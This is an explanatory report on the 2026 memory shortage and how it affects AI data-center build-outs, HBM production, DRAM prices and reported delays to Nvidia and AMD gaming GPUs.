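# How the 2026 memory shortage affects AI data-center construction and GPU roadmaps

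## What memory do AI data centers use, and why is it scarce in 2026?

The 2026 memory shortage is a worldwide shortage of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory that holds the programs and data a computer is using. It began in late 2025, when the companies building AI data centers ordered more memory than manufacturers could produce, and it has continued through 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's DRAM. Makers of phones and PCs compete with AI data centers for the same supply and pay the same higher prices.

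A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and it loses its data when the power goes off. Flash memory, which keeps its data without power and is used in storage drives, is a separate product with its own prices. Manufacturers pattern DRAM cells onto silicon wafers and cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. The number of wafers factories can process each month limits how much DRAM of all types the industry can make. The types differ mainly in how the maker wires and packages the dies, which determines how fast the memory is and what it costs.

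### The memory in an AI rack

Nvidia's main AI system of 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a single rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, which do the AI calculations, and 36 Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that keep the GPUs supplied with work. Beside each GPU are eight stacks of HBM4, the 2026 generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Han and Chen reported in the trade paper DIGITIMES Asia that Micron's version holds 36 GB in a stack of twelve dies, so eight stacks hold 288 GB. The 72 GPUs together have 20,736 GB, which matches the 20.7 TB in Nvidia's specifications.

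HBM's advantage over DDR5, the standard memory in ordinary servers, is speed. Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, puts one HBM4 stack at more than 2 terabytes per second and one DDR5 module at 50 to 100 gigabytes per second. At launch, Nvidia promised 22 TB/s for each Rubin GPU, enough to read the GPU's entire 288 GB of memory in 13 milliseconds. Eight fast DDR5 modules would need 360 milliseconds to read the same amount. Nvidia has since lowered the promised speed to 19.2 TB/s. In *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) had expected the first shipments to fall short because Nvidia had asked for signaling speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4 and the memory makers were struggling to reach them.

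Memory speed matters this much because of how language models generate text, as described in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the GPU reads the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for each earlier token. It then adds the new token's results to the cache. The weights and cache are both stored in HBM, and the GPU usually spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

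The Vera CPUs use LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM also used in smartphones. In the NVL72 it comes on small removable cards called SOCAMM modules. Each CPU has eight modules of up to 192 GB, for a total of about 1.5 TB. Nvidia originally specified 54 TB of LPDDR5X for the whole rack, or 75 TB of memory including the HBM. The LPDDR5X makes up nearly three quarters of that total and equals the memory in 4,500 phones with 12 GB each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the CPUs schedule work for the GPUs, route KV-cache data and run the control software for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps.

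CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that Nvidia advertised the rack as having 50% more HBM than the preceding Blackwell rack. That comparison is with the first Blackwell version, and the later GB300 already had 288 GB per GPU, according to Chu and colleagues. Maximum CPU memory grew more, tripling, which has made Nvidia a very large buyer of low-power DRAM, a type of memory that used to go mostly to phone makers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher whose estimates much of the industry uses, forecasts in *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) that AI servers could overtake smartphones as the largest market for this memory between 2028 and 2030. The same release reports that Nvidia has halved the LPDDR5X on its modules for lack of supply.

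An AI data center also needs general-purpose servers, which store and fetch data and run the programs that AI agents call on. These servers use DDR5 on plug-in modules called RDIMMs, while the NVL72's specification doesn't include DDR5. The number of general-purpose servers is growing relative to the number of GPUs. 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher Counterpoint that cloud AI infrastructure has gone from four GPUs per CPU to two, and is moving toward one.

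GDDR7 is the graphics memory on gaming cards. It is slower than HBM but costs less per gigabyte and doesn't need HBM's complex packaging, so it suits some cheaper AI chips. Nvidia chose it for the Rubin CPX, a chip designed to process long prompts. Chu and colleagues explain that a model can process many tokens at once while reading a prompt, so computation is usually the limit and much of HBM's bandwidth would go unused.

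### How manufacturers make HBM

An HBM production line differs from an ordinary DRAM line mainly in its equipment for vertical wiring. As Patel and colleagues describe, the manufacturer etches narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry power and data up and down the finished stack. Machines then grind the wafer thin, holding it on a temporary carrier wafer, until the ends of the vias are exposed. They also add tiny metal bumps to both faces. Every die in a stack except the top one has vias. A company that wants to convert DRAM capacity to HBM mainly lacks the tools for making vias, and the industry now quotes HBM capacity in terms of TSVs.

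Bonding machines then stack eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die, a logic chip that passes signals between the processor and the memory layers above it. The vias are about 40 micrometers apart, so the machines have to place each die to within a few micrometers or better. SK Hynix forms all the joints in a stack at once and fills the gaps with a molding compound, while Samsung and Micron place a film between layers and press and heat each layer in turn, which is slower. The industry standard long limited the stack's height to 720 micrometers and now allows 775, so adding layers requires thinner dies, which warp and crack more easily.

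In the last step, packaging, the finished stack goes next to the processor on an interposer, a base of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. HBM4 has about 2,000 data connections per stack, up from about 1,000 in HBM3E, the previous generation, according to Micron's August 2026 presentation at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, as reported in ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). To keep these wires short, designers put the stacks right against the edge of the processor. Patel and colleagues note that only two of the four edges are available, since the other two carry the chip's remaining connections. Designers stack memory vertically because there is too little edge space to get enough capacity by placing memory chips side by side.

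A single failed bond can also ruin the whole stack. Patel and colleagues use the simplest model, in which a stack with *n* bonds works with probability *p*ⁿ if each bond succeeds with probability *p*. At 99% per bond, an 8-Hi stack (eight DRAM dies, and eight bonds counting the one to the base die) succeeds 92% of the time, a 12-Hi stack 89% and a 16-Hi stack 85%. A failed stack can waste a dozen working dies. Real losses are higher because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over twelve. Patel and colleagues think the bigger yield problem comes earlier, in making dies that can deliver enough power up the stack.

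### Three wafers' worth of silicon for one

Micron says that a given capacity of HBM3E consumes about three times as much silicon as the same capacity of DDR5. This is partly because the vias take up room on every HBM die. Patel and colleagues compare an SK Hynix DDR4 die, which stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter, with an SK Hynix HBM3 die, which stores 0.16. On those numbers, HBM needs 1.85 times the area per gigabit. Failed dies and failed stacks likely account for most of the remaining factor of about 1.6, but this estimate is rough because the comparison mixes companies and product generations.

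The ratio is somewhat worse for HBM4. According to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026), Micron executive vice president Sumit Sadana said in August 2026 that making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of DDR supply, and that the ratio would approach 4:1 as the company moves through HBM4 to its successor, HBM4E. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron's head of operations also put the ratio above three and rising with each generation. A figure between three and four for HBM4 is therefore reasonable, but all of these numbers come from Micron, which has an interest in attributing high prices to manufacturing difficulty. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by an outside semiconductor consultant who writes as mkwsemiconductors, estimates that HBM3 costs 3.5 to 4 times as much as DDR5. This supports Micron's ratio but doesn't confirm it, because the cost includes stacking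 and testing as well as wafers.

Most of the silicon in a modern AI chip package is memory. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) reports a Micron engineer's calculation for the Hot Chips conference that memory makes up about 90% of the semiconductor area in a package with two GPU dies and eight HBM4 stacks of 12 DRAM dies each. A Rubin GPU has this layout, with 96 DRAM dies in total, so an NVL72 rack contains 6,912, not counting the CPUs' memory.

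If one wafer of ordinary DRAM yields one unit of memory, a factory that processes 100 wafers a month can make 100 units of ordinary DRAM or about 33 units of HBM. If HBM needs four times as many wafers per unit as ordinary DRAM, rather than three, the factory can make only 25 units of it.

| Wafers moved to HBM | Ordinary DRAM (units) | HBM at 3:1 (units) | Total at 3:1 | Total at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
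| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 85 |
| 40 | 60 | 13.3 | 73.3 | 70 |

Moving 20 of every 100 wafers to HBM cuts total memory output by 13% at the 3:1 ratio and the supply of ordinary DRAM by 20%. If a share *s* of wafers goes to HBM and the ratio is *r*, total output falls by *s*(1 − 1/*r*). The consultant estimates that HBM makes up 11% of all DRAM bits. At 3:1, those bits would take up about 27% of wafers, and the industry would produce about 18% less memory than if it made no HBM. The consultant expects HBM to reach about 20% of bits within four years, which would take half of all wafers at 4:1.

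Memory makers now have a financial reason to move some production from HBM back to DDR5. TrendForce calculates that since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 for 64 GB server modules has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, and more profit too. HBM fell behind because memory makers agree its prices for a year at a time, while prices for other DRAM change every quarter. TrendForce expects suppliers to respond by shifting production toward DDR5. Any wafers that return to DDR5 would ease the shortage of server memory but tighten the supply of HBM.

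### How the shortage arose

The shortage followed a slump in 2022 and 2023, when demand for PCs and phones fell after the pandemic, memory prices collapsed, and the three big makers lost money, cut production and spent less on new equipment. Since a new memory factory takes years to build, they had little spare capacity when orders recovered.

Demand for HBM then grew because companies bought more accelerators (chips built for AI work) and each accelerator carried more memory. Nvidia's A100 had 80 GB per GPU, the GB200 generation had 192 GB, and Rubin has 288 GB, 3.6 times as much as the A100.

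In the second half of 2025, orders for ordinary server memory also rose sharply. Cloud companies were shifting effort from training models to running them for users, and they began adding general-purpose servers alongside their AI racks. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that they had mostly bought HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest DDR5 modules, but now wanted DDR5 modules of many sizes. Some of the early orders were for memory they didn't need yet. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, citing TrendForce, reports that AI servers were being installed faster than expected and that the big cloud companies responded by building up DDR5 stocks and planning purchases for 2026 and 2027.

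Memory is scarce because HBM took capacity away from other types of DRAM, and AI companies then started buying those types in bulk as well. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, links shortages across industries to AI demand for HBM, which is commonly named as the sole cause. Sales figures only partly support that view. According to Counterpoint, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but DDR revenue rose 500% and LPDDR revenue almost 400%, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell. HBM's annual prices lag behind the market, so its revenue understates how much wafer capacity it uses, but a shortage of HBM alone would still not have produced these figures.

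Buyers have few other suppliers. Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint puts the Chinese maker CXMT at 9%. Buyers have even fewer options for the HBM4 in Vera Rubin. In February, Chu and colleagues thought Micron was effectively no longer a contender to supply it, but by August TrendForce reported that all three large makers were doing so.

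### How far prices have risen

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually monthly or quarterly. These prices began rising steeply in the last quarter of 2025, and forecasters repeatedly underestimated the increases. In late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 45–50%, according to later TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq (2026). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%. If that forecast held, prices nearly tripled in six months.

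Over a full year the rise is larger. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the building block of server and PC memory, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, about five and a half times as much, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The article also quotes Counterpoint's average price for all DRAM, which was $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, up from 20 to 30 cents before the boom. The volume of memory shipped grew only about 4% in that quarter. Older types have become expensive too, because the large makers are giving priority to server memory. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reached a record $27.50 in October 2026, more per gigabit than the newer DDR5 cost a month earlier, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026).

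Memory prices have risen more slowly since the spring. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a 13–18% rise in conventional DRAM prices in the third quarter, and the firm expects a 10–15% rise in the fourth. The slowdown is weak evidence that supply is catching up. Evertiq reports that TrendForce attributes it to long-term agreements, which now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and to PC and phone makers, which can hardly absorb further increases.

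Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, slipped a little in late November. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that the same 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell by about 1% to $42.71, still far above its October contract price. In that article, TrendForce expects the DRAM shortage to last through 2027, with contract prices rising more slowly and perhaps leveling off in the second half of the year.

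## Which AI projects and data centers has the memory shortage delayed?

Several executives have said that the memory shortage is delaying projects, but no AI data center owner appears to have publicly blamed a late opening on it. There is better evidence that some servers have been built with less memory than planned and that some have cost far more than customers expected. Evidence of late deliveries is weaker and comes mostly from companies that sell servers or chips.

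### Lip-Bu Tan's statements

The most direct claim of delay comes from Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of Intel, which makes processors for PCs and servers. Tan said at a conference held by the networking company Cisco on February 3, 2026, that two of the main memory makers had told him to expect no relief until 2028. Bass's Bloomberg article, *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028* (2026), reports the remarks but mentions no delayed projects. Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are readier to sign long contracts at high prices. Tan also called memory the biggest bottleneck for AI infrastructure, according to Constellation Research's *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption*. In June, he again described memory as a pressure point, on the No Priors podcast, as the Miami Herald reported.

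Tan spoke of delays on September 15 at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, California, when asked which problems he hoped founders of AI infrastructure companies would solve. The longest quotation is in *英特尔CEO陈立武：内存短缺还会继续恶化，去年年初我就提醒了* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's version of a Seoul Economic Daily report. In it, Tan said that capacity was very limited, many projects had to wait because they couldn't get enough memory, prices were five to seven times their earlier level, and things would get worse. 황 (2026), in *립부 탄 인텔 CEO "내년 메모리 품귀 더 심해진다"*, reported the same talk for a Korean news site and wrote of "some" delayed projects rather than many. In 황's report, Tan says the shortage will worsen in 2027, but Fan (2026), in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*, has him saying only that it could.

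Tan's quoted words don't mention HBM or data-center construction in either version. HBM comes up only in 황's paraphrase, as part of the explanation for high demand. The type of memory matters because a shortage of HBM holds back GPUs, while a shortage of other DRAM can hold back ordinary servers, laptops or phones. In IT之家's version, Tan next says that makers of cheaper phones and laptops find memory especially hard to get. Given the question and the audience, he probably had AI projects in mind, but a "project" could just as easily be a company's order for a few racks as a new building. The exact English wording is hard to check because both accounts are translations and Intel (2026), in its notice of the event, promised a video only for a different session.

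Tan's price figure is consistent with the roughly five-and-a-half-fold rise in DDR5 contract prices. His forecast for 2027 is more pessimistic than that of TrendForce, which expects the shortage to last but prices to rise more slowly.

A day before the Santa Clara talk, Tan said at .conf26, the software company Splunk's conference in Denver, that Intel could serve only about half its customers (IT之家, *英特尔CEO陈立武称CPU需求旺盛，目前只能满足约50%客户需求*, 2026). He was talking about CPUs, so the remark is not evidence of a memory delay.

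On October 12, at a DBS bank event in Singapore, Tan said that AI hardware would stay scarce for another two to three years, according to IT之家's *英特尔CEO陈立武：未来两到三年AI硬件将持续短缺* (2026). That would mean until late 2028 or 2029, somewhat later than the date he had relayed in February, although he was now speaking of AI hardware in general. He also named money as the first constraint while the infrastructure is being built, whereas in February he had named memory.

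Intel has conflicting interests in the memory shortage. It is the largest maker of PC processors, and expensive memory makes PCs harder to sell. David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, warned that DRAM prices and supply could limit the company's 2026 revenue, mainly in PCs, in remarks collected by the market researcher IDC (2026). This was happening by autumn, when Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, reported that Intel's PC revenue fell 5% in the third quarter from a year earlier and that the company expected a further 20% drop from the third quarter to the fourth. Tan blamed memory prices and availability, which gives investors a cause outside Intel's control. Talk of scarce HBM also helps Intel promote its data-center GPU, which uses LPDDR instead, as 권 (2026) reported in *인텔 "데이터센터 GPU에 LPDDR 활용 확대"…차세대 메모리 협력 모색*.

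Intel also sells server CPUs, however, and gains when data centers go ahead. On the October earnings call, Tan named three things, none of them memory, that kept Intel from meeting demand from AI customers: manufacturing problems, a shortage of the substrates used in chip packaging, and an explosion at a factory in Israel. He was explaining Intel's own output rather than its customers' projects, so this doesn't contradict what he said in September, but it also doesn't provide an example of a project delayed by the memory shortage.

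### Four effects that "delay" can mean

An executive who says memory has delayed a project may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

| Effect | How scarce memory could cause it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction doesn't start | The owner holds back a site because it can't secure servers to fill it | No named case |
| A finished building has no servers | Servers wait at the factory for memory | General statements from server makers, but no named site |
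| Servers ship with less memory | The maker fits smaller modules or reuses old ones | Reported at Nvidia and Google |
| The customer can't afford the order | The server maker passes on the price of memory | Large price increases, but no named cancellation |

Memory arrives at a data center inside the servers, which are installed near the end of the project, after the owner has land, permits, a building and a grid connection. A memory shortage should therefore mainly delay the servers. It would stop construction only if an owner decided that a building wasn't worth starting without the servers.

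### Buildings

Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of the data-center capacity planned for the year could be late. The figure isn't broken down by cause, so it can't be attributed to the memory shortage. In October, research firms at SEMICON West, a chip-industry trade show, discussed obstacles besides chips that could slow AI data centers in the United States. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) lists these as power and the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding. Any of them can delay a site that has all the memory it needs.

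Elon Musk, whose companies build AI data centers, has said that suppliers' chip output will be a limit and that "maybe memory is an even bigger limiter than AI logic", as quoted in IDC's April collection. He was predicting a constraint and did not report a delayed data center.

### Late servers

Dell, one of the largest makers of AI servers, has said the most about late deliveries. It had $95 billion of unfilled AI orders at the end of its second fiscal quarter, in mid-2026. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Dell* (2026), the supply of memory directly limits how fast Dell can fill them, and a shortage of either HBM or ordinary DRAM can hold up a whole server. The article also reports that chief executive Michael Dell warned that both shortages could worsen in 2027. It comes from a small Hungarian site, draws on the German site Hardwareluxx, and gives no source for the claim about the backlog.

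The $95 billion backlog is also a poor measure of delay. A backlog includes orders that customers want in later quarters, and it grows with demand even if every server ships on time.

At a company event in New York on October 20, Dell senior vice president David Schmoock said that projects may need 60, 90 or 120 extra days when the customer brings Dell in late. EconoTimes' *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines* (2026) attributes the delays to a combination of scarce components and late ordering. The estimate therefore applies to business customers who didn't plan ahead, and nobody has said how much of the extra time is due to memory. Dell also has a commercial reason to want orders earlier.

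Inventec, a leading maker of server motherboards, had already forecast in July that gaps in memory and CPU supply would keep widening from the third quarter and could disrupt server shipments (Lee, 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*).

Lee also cites a supply-chain source who said that some companies avoid talking about shortages because they fear that suppliers will redirect parts to other customers. If the source is right, the lack of named cases is only weak evidence that memory delays are rare.

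There is better evidence that memory hasn't stopped the build-out as a whole. Martin wrote in late October that hyperscalers, which are companies running very large data centers, and specialist AI clouds were still deploying new sites at great speed. Intel's data-center revenue grew faster in the third quarter than it had in 15 years. That growth would be surprising if a large share of its customers had no memory for their CPUs, although some may be stockpiling processors while they wait. *Full speed ahead* (Albertson, 2026) reports that engineers from Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Broadcom and other companies described how they were building AI infrastructure as fast as they could, at the same summit where Tan spoke of delays. In none of these accounts does a company say that a particular site is on schedule, and a company can build very quickly and still be behind its plan.

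### Servers with less memory

A server maker that can't get enough memory can put less in each machine instead of shipping late. Nvidia, for example, has halved the LPDDR5X CPU memory in its Vera Rubin racks from 54 TB to 27 TB, according to TrendForce. With that change, 5,400 TB of LPDDR5X is enough for 200 racks instead of 100. If LPDDR5X was the part in shortest supply, Nvidia has avoided a delay, and this effect of the shortage wouldn't show up in a count of late deliveries.

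Google also avoids waiting by installing DDR4 from retired servers in new ones, according to ServerNews' *Из-за дефицита памяти Google поставит DDR4 из списанных серверов в новые серверы* (2026). A Google representative cited in the article said the company was also developing software and hardware to make up for the shortage. Google therefore acknowledges that memory constrains its servers, but it describes a workaround rather than a postponed data center.

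Smaller buyers have fewer such options. In *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope*, Desmond (2026) attributed shortages of many types of equipment to the hyperscalers' demand and collected advice from analysts, resellers and vendors on keeping AI projects going without the preferred equipment.

### Orders that cost more than planned

Server makers have raised prices even for customers who had already signed contracts. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that prices had risen by up to 45% months after signing, and that the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory had tripled. Amir (2026) named HPE and Dell among the companies reportedly doing this in *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*.

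The customers in Ferreira's report were financial firms building data centers, and they paid the high prices because, as quoted in the report, "the compute is valuable". Financial firms can afford more than most buyers, so their willingness to pay is weak evidence that universities, startups or ordinary companies would do the same.

For a customer with a fixed budget, a price increase is more likely to shrink a project than to cancel it. At 45% more per server, the budget for 100 servers buys 69. If the price triples, it buys 33, and the project may still open on time with a third of the intended machines. Renting computing power instead doesn't avoid the problem. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that shortages of memory and chip packaging were also affecting cloud prices.

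## Are Nvidia and AMD postponing new GPUs until 2028?

The reports of a delay to 2028 that spread in September 2026 are about gaming GPUs, namely Nvidia's GeForce RTX 60 series and most of AMD's cards based on its RDNA 5 design. The reports come from two pseudonymous leakers, and neither company had announced a release date for these cards at the time. The AI accelerators that Nvidia and AMD had planned for the second half of 2026 have shipped, and Nvidia says its roadmap is on track.

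### Where the 2028 date comes from

*New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date* (Andreadis, 2026) reported on September 14 that the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead claimed the RTX 60 cards would launch in the first half of 2027. Two days later, a leaker called Kepler_L2 rejected the claim on the AnandTech forums. According to IT之家's *消息称英伟达RTX 60与AMD RDNA 5游戏显卡将推迟至2028年发布* (2026), Kepler_L2 wrote that AMD planned to release some RDNA 5 products, code-named AT2, in 2027, and that everything else from AMD and Nvidia would have to wait until 2028.

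The news sites that reported the post took "everything else" to mean gaming cards. Out of context, the phrase could seem to include AI accelerators, but both companies were starting to ship new accelerators in volume at about that time. TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* describes AT2 as probably an upper-midrange chip, possibly with 12 GB of memory. Silva's *Leaker claims next-gen gaming GPUs delayed to 2028* calls it unclear whether AT2 will be a flagship or a mainstream product.

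On September 21 another leaker, kopite7kimi, moved an earlier RTX 60 forecast from the second half of 2027 to 2028. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) and TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* both covered the post. The two leakers' agreement only modestly supports the 2028 date, because kopite7kimi posted five days after Kepler_L2 and they may share sources. Moore's Law Is Dead provides only weak evidence against that date, because the channel had earlier cited an Nvidia source who didn't expect the RTX 60 in 2027 at all, as Notebookcheck reported.

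The idea of a delay predates these posts and has a better source. In February, Ma and Liu's *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage*, published by the technology news site The Information, reported that Nvidia would release no new gaming GPU in 2026. The article cited "two people with direct knowledge of the matter", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year*. One of them said that Nvidia had scheduled mass production of the RTX 60 for the end of 2027 and would now start later.

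Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028* points out that production at the end of 2027 would probably have meant a launch at the CES trade show in January 2028. If so, Nvidia never planned to sell the cards in 2027, and the September posts don't necessarily describe a further delay. The delay could be a few months within 2028, or up to a year and a half if kopite7kimi's earlier forecast was right and the cards arrive at the end of 2028.

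AMD's original date for RDNA 5 is even less certain. Jacobs reports in *AMD RDNA 5 and Nvidia Rubin GPUs could both slip* that in June, the companies that build graphics cards with AMD's chips gave the Dutch site Tweakers estimates ranging from mid-2027 to early 2028.

Nvidia has acknowledged the memory shortage but not the delay. In January it told the German site Hardwareluxx that demand for its gaming GPUs was strong, memory supply was constrained and it was still shipping every model, The FPS Review reported. After The Information's report in February, Nvidia repeated to Tom's Hardware that demand was strong but didn't comment directly on the delays (*Report claims Nvidia will not be releasing any new RTX gaming GPUs*). AMD has also acknowledged that the shortage affects consumer GPUs.

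A 2028 launch would be unusually late. The RTX 50 series came out in January 2025, so the gap would be at least three years, while TechSpot puts the average gap between generations at about 26 months.

### How the shortage reaches gaming cards

Gaming cards use GDDR7, which memory makers produce from the same supply of wafers as HBM. IT之家 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that contract prices for general-purpose DRAM will peak in the fourth quarter of 2026, but that graphics memory will stay scarce for longer because it shares production lines with HBM. Memory makers also have a reason to make server DDR5 instead of GDDR7, since a wafer of server DDR5 now earns them more than a wafer of HBM.

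Nvidia is also reserving its limited memory supply for AI accelerators and making fewer of its current RTX 50 cards, according to an account by The Information summarized in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026). The usual explanation is that data-center chips earn more per wafer. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, reports that data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue, in the quarter ending October 25, which left about $8.2 billion for gaming and everything else.

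However, revenue shares don't show what Nvidia earns per wafer, and whether the explanation holds may depend on which wafers are scarce. It is plausible for processor wafers, since a Rubin GPU has two large processor dies and sells for many times the price of a typical gaming card. It is less obvious for memory wafers. At Micron's ratio of three to one, the 288 GB of HBM in a Rubin GPU takes as much silicon as 864 GB of ordinary DRAM. If GDDR7 needs about as much silicon per gigabyte as DDR5, that would be enough for 54 gaming cards with 16 GB each, or 72 cards at four to one. For the explanation to hold at the lower ratio, Nvidia would have to earn more from one Rubin GPU than from 54 gaming GPUs. It may well do so, but Blackwood notes that the company hasn't given an average selling price for Vera Rubin systems.

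### The RTX 50 Super

The best evidence that memory has held back a gaming product is the reported delay of the RTX 50 Super, an update of Nvidia's current cards that many people expected at CES in January 2026. *Nvidia's RTX 50-series Super refresh is delayed* summarizes a report by The Information that Nvidia's managers decided in December 2025 to put AI chips first and not release the update on schedule. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia had reportedly finished the design.

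In July, reports suggested that the GPUs might be ready but held back by expensive 3 GB GDDR7 chips, according to TechSpot. Most RTX 50 cards use 2 GB chips. Switching to 3 GB chips takes a card with eight memory chips from 16 GB to 24 GB without a new processor design. The extra memory is the main attraction of such an update, so a shortage of 3 GB chips removes most of the reason to launch it.

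The product's future is unclear. IT之家 reported that some observers thought Nvidia had canceled it, while others expected it to fill the gap before the RTX 60. Moore's Law Is Dead expected it in 2027, according to Notebookcheck.

The Information also reports that the delay to the RTX 50 Super has pushed back the RTX 60. This would explain how a shortage in 2026 could affect cards that weren't due to enter production until the end of 2027, since Nvidia would have little reason to replace the Super cards soon after launching them.

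### Memory, profit and weak demand

The memory shortage has limited production of gaming cards. Club386's *Nvidia will make up to 40% fewer GeForce GPUs next year* reported rumors that Nvidia would cut production in the first half of 2026, starting with the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply To These Three RTX 50* reported that Asus, which makes graphics cards with Nvidia's chips, later confirmed that memory shortages had temporarily reduced its output of both models but denied discontinuing them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in February that gaming supply would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia warns of constrained supply of gaming GPUs*.

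Profit probably determines which products Nvidia cuts. Club386 notes that the RTX 5080 has the same 16 GB of GDDR7 as the two models reportedly cut first but brings in more money, so Nvidia can earn more from limited memory by putting it into the RTX 5080. The same reasoning would favor AI chips over gaming cards. In this sense, scarcity and profit are parts of one explanation, although press reports often present them as alternatives. On September 16, TechSpot attributed the 2028 date mainly to the higher profits from AI, and on September 21 to the memory crisis. Kepler_L2's post, as paraphrased by IT之家, gives dates but no cause.

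Weak demand is a better explanation for AMD than for Nvidia. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's combined revenue from PC processors and gaming fell in the third quarter. Chief executive Lisa Su said that PC sales had slowed because memory and other components cost more, and that AMD was planning for a double-digit percentage fall in PC shipments in 2027. Lower expected PC sales give AMD a reason to launch new graphics cards later, but memory prices are partly responsible for those lower sales. Nvidia described demand as strong in January, and TechSpot reported in September that the RTX 5090 often sold for $7,000 to $9,000. These prices suggest that demand for at least the most expensive cards still exceeds Nvidia's supply.

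AT2 would fit the memory explanation if the rumored specifications are right. It would have 12 GB of memory, compared with 32 GB for the RDNA 5 flagship that Kepler_L2 has also described, so AMD could make more than twice as many AT2 cards from the same memory supply.

Postponing a card until 2028 may not avoid the memory shortage. SK Hynix, which profits from high prices, expects it to last until 2030, according to TechSpot. IT之家 points out that the RTX 60 would probably need even more memory than the RTX 50 Super.

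### The timetable for AI accelerators

Leaks about gaming cards say little about accelerators, which use different memory and have priority for supply. Their official dates have held so far.

| Accelerator | Latest date or status | Change to the official date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Shipped in the quarter ending October 25, 2026 | None: planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | None announced |
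| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | None announced |
| AMD MI455X | Volume shipments began in the third quarter of 2026 | None: planned for 2026 |
| AMD MI500 | 2027 | None announced |

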